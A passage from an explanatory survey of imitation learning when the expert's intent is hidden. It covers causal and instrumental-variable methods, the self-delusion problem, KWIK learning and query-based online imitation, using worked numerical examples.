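Swamy and colleagues prove that this approach and querying the expert can both match the expert's average reward in the long run. This requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden context, that the imitator can recover from early mistakes, and that it has a policy available that can approach the expert's behaviour as the history grows. For behavioural cloning, they prove only a weaker bound, which adds up the errors from the whole run, and they show that the imitator does that badly in some problems.

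A long-run average doesn't measure the harm done by early mistakes. Some mistakes can be corrected, such as a car taking the wrong exit, but others can't, such as a surgical robot making a wrong cut.

They compared cloning with DAgger on simulated robots that had to run at a speed only the expert knew. The cloned policy performed worse on average when given the last five steps of history, whereas DAgger's performance didn't decline sharply. They didn't test inverse reinforcement learning on these robots.

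Vuorio and colleagues tested a version of it, the adversarial method GAIL, on three simulated control tasks. GAIL beat naive cloning on one and did worse on the other two. It also failed to match the expert in the bandit. A policy that always chose the same action could earn GAIL's highest reward, whereas the expert varied its actions.

### Inferring the hidden variable from what happens next

Vuorio and colleagues' own method needs no expert during training, but it does need the environment:

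1. The imitator explores, choosing actions without access to the true *z*.
2. An encoder infers *z* from the situations and actions so far, and a decoder uses *z* to predict the next situation. Variational training fits both, much as in a CVAE.
3. The encoder estimates *z* for each recorded demonstration.
4. Behavioural cloning trains a policy that takes the situation and the estimated *z*.
5. When the imitator acts, it updates its estimate of *z* after every step.

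Here, the encoder has to learn to infer *z* from how the environment responds, because the exploratory actions carry no independent information about *z*. A standard CVAE would learn to infer *z* from the expert's actions.

In the bandit problem, a cloned network with memory closely matched the naive calculation, including its mistakes, while the new method closely matched the correct calculation. The control tasks were landing a spacecraft whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, running at a hidden target speed, and reaching a hidden goal. The method clearly beat naive cloning on all three, matching DAgger on two and coming close on the third. The experts were programs that supplied unlimited demonstrations.

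The method's main limit for inferring intent is that it works only if *z* affects what happens next. Swapped engine controls have such an effect, but a passenger's unspoken preference for A over B doesn't change how a car moves, so exploring the roads can't reveal it. The passenger's reactions might. The method also assumes that *z* stays fixed throughout a run.

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can be enough if there are infinitely many demonstrations, each is infinitely long, and each includes every action in every situation infinitely often. A person who always avoids the puddle never provides such a demonstration.

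### Hidden causes in recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 also considers hidden influences other than intent. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes what the expert knew from noise that nobody saw. In its example, airline staff know about holidays and events that are missing from the data. Changing operating costs also affect ticket prices, but the staff don't know those costs when they set the profit margin. An imitator should copy how the staff react to holidays without copying the noise from costs.

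If the noise lasts several days, yesterday's price helps predict today's noise, and a cloned policy learns to reproduce it. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is added to the expert's action and that noise from *k* steps ago is unrelated to noise now. The history up to that point, h_{t−k}, can then serve as an instrument, a quantity that helps predict the current situation but is independent of the current noise. They look for a policy π that satisfies

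E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | h_{t−k}] = 0,

where hₜ is the full history. The policy's errors must therefore average to zero for any given older history. The method did better than earlier causal methods on simulated ticket pricing and robot tasks, but the instrument gets weaker as *k* grows. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) also uses instruments, and allows one hidden influence to affect many successive actions.

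Instrumental variables remove the noise but don't prevent self-delusion, because Shao and colleagues' target policy still infers what the expert knew from the whole history, including the imitator's own actions once it takes over. With no lasting noise, the target is the same as in ordinary cloning with history, so the policy would still fixate on one arm in the bandit.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how a misleading input can make an imitator fail. An expert who knows which way a simulated robot is facing steers it through a maze, but the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the recordings, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns. If the imitator relies on it, a change in the wind can send the robot into a wall. Given a diagram of what causes what, the imitator can work out that it should ignore the compass. The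 new methods, which use such a diagram, reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods without one almost always failed. However, the researchers designed these tasks to contain misleading inputs, and the new methods need someone to supply the diagram.

Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, consider hidden states that the imitator can only measure with error, such as a patient's condition. Their method looks for the action the expert would take most often across the whole population if everyone had the same visible state. In tests on intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions, its accuracy stayed stable when the measurement error changed, while cloning that relied on the measurements became much less accurate. But following the majority serves individuals poorly. If 60% of passengers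 with the same visible state want to go to A, an imitator using this method would also take the other 40% there.

### Sampling, averaging or asking

Even an imitator that assigns the correct probability to each possible intent has to act while it is still uncertain. Suppose a passenger wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

The car could sample one destination and keep it. Its behaviour would be consistent, and over many trips it would reproduce how often passengers choose each place. But it would have only a 52% chance (0.6² + 0.4²) of taking this passenger to the right place, compared with 60% if it always chose A.

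It could also draw a new destination whenever it gets new evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that an imitator is doing Thompson sampling, a standard way to learn by trial and error, if it samples an intent from the correct posterior and then acts as an expert with that intent would. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's. Trying an unlikely arm in the bandit does little harm and provides useful evidence, but in the car the same method means sometimes driving towards B to see whether the passenger objects.

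The effect of averaging depends on what is averaged. Averaging the steering angles can cause a collision, and averaging the action probabilities can make the car keep changing direction. Averaging the reward functions avoids both problems, but it sends the car to A without finding out what this passenger wants. Vuorio and colleagues' imitator averages the codes by acting on the mean of its estimate of *z*. That made little difference in their tests, but it would be dangerous if the mean lay between the codes for left and right.

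The car can decide whether to ask by comparing the penalty for asking with the expected penalty for a mistake. Suppose a question has a penalty of 1 and going to the wrong place has a penalty of 10. If there is a 40% chance that A is wrong, driving there without asking has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the car should ask. It should stop asking only when the probability of one destination reaches 90%.

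Self-delusion can make the car stop asking too soon. If it begins driving towards A and again counts its own moves as evidence of the passenger's intent, its probability for A rises from 60% to 86% after one move and to 96% after two. It then stops asking, although the passenger has told it nothing.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

A system can also decide whether to ask by checking whether the plausible explanations disagree. Taylor and colleagues illustrated this in 2016 with a parable about an army that trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to sort the pictures by brightness. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that would notice the lack of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask about them.

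"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, introduced in 2008, does this by keeping every hypothesis that still fits the data. If they all give the same answer, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the answer. In the parable, the user might care about the type of tank or about brightness. These two hypotheses give different answers for an American tank in bright sunshine, so the system asks.

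A KWIK learner asks only a limited number of questions, and under certain conditions it makes no critical errors. Unlike many methods, it doesn't need new cases to resemble the training data. But in 2016 efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as a small finite list. The guarantees also require one of the hypotheses to be correct. A variant that relaxes this requirement may need a number of answers that grows exponentially with the number of input features, even for linear hypotheses.

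### Online imitation with queries

People don't always act the same way, so two good hypotheses may give different probabilities without either being wrong. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, adapt the idea to demonstrators who act partly at random. At each step, their imitator does the following:

1. It calculates a posterior over models of the demonstrator, using only actions that the demonstrator chose.
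2. It ranks the models by posterior probability. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and those ranked above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models of the demonstrator remain. One predicts left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and the other predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with 0.1, and it asks the demonstrator with the remaining 0.3. The imitator's own choices don't count as evidence when it narrows down the models, so acting on a guess can't make that guess look more likely.

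As long as the true model is among those it keeps, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. If *w* is the prior probability of the true model, the imitator keeps that model at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. Cohen and colleagues also limit how much it asks:

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

Here θₜ is the probability of asking at step *t*, and |A| is the number of actions. Since the total is finite, questions must become rarer over time, although they may never stop. The proof doesn't require an environment that restarts after mistakes.

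The limit can be extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the imitator keeps the true model with probability at least 99%, but it could ask at every step for nearly five quadrillion steps without exceeding the limit.

The imitator asked far less in a simulated example where the demonstrator chose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible models, one of which was the true demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

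Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remain unlikely with the imitator in control, provided the environment responds to both in the same way. This guarantee is also weak in practice. Over 100 steps, with the same numbers as above, it gives a useful limit only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10 to the power of −1.6 million, so it is most useful for things the demonstrator would never do.

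The imitator also asks only when the models disagree, so it may not ask even when it is unclear what the person wants today. If every model predicts that the demonstrator goes left half the time and right half the time, the imitator picks a direction at random without asking. This correctly reproduces the demonstrator's usual behaviour, but it can take a passenger who has a destination in mind the wrong way.

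Cohen and colleagues say a main weakness of their approach is that the true demonstrator must be among the imitator's models, which they say is often unrealistic. Suppose the imitator has only two models, one of a person going to A and one of a person going to B, and both predict that the person will almost certainly go straight on at the next corner. If the person wants to turn right towards C, the imitator will almost always go straight on without asking.

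The earlier "none of these" candidate would help here. Because there are four possible moves, an imitator that keeps this candidate among its models can go straight on by itself at most a quarter of the time, so it would usually ask about the corner.
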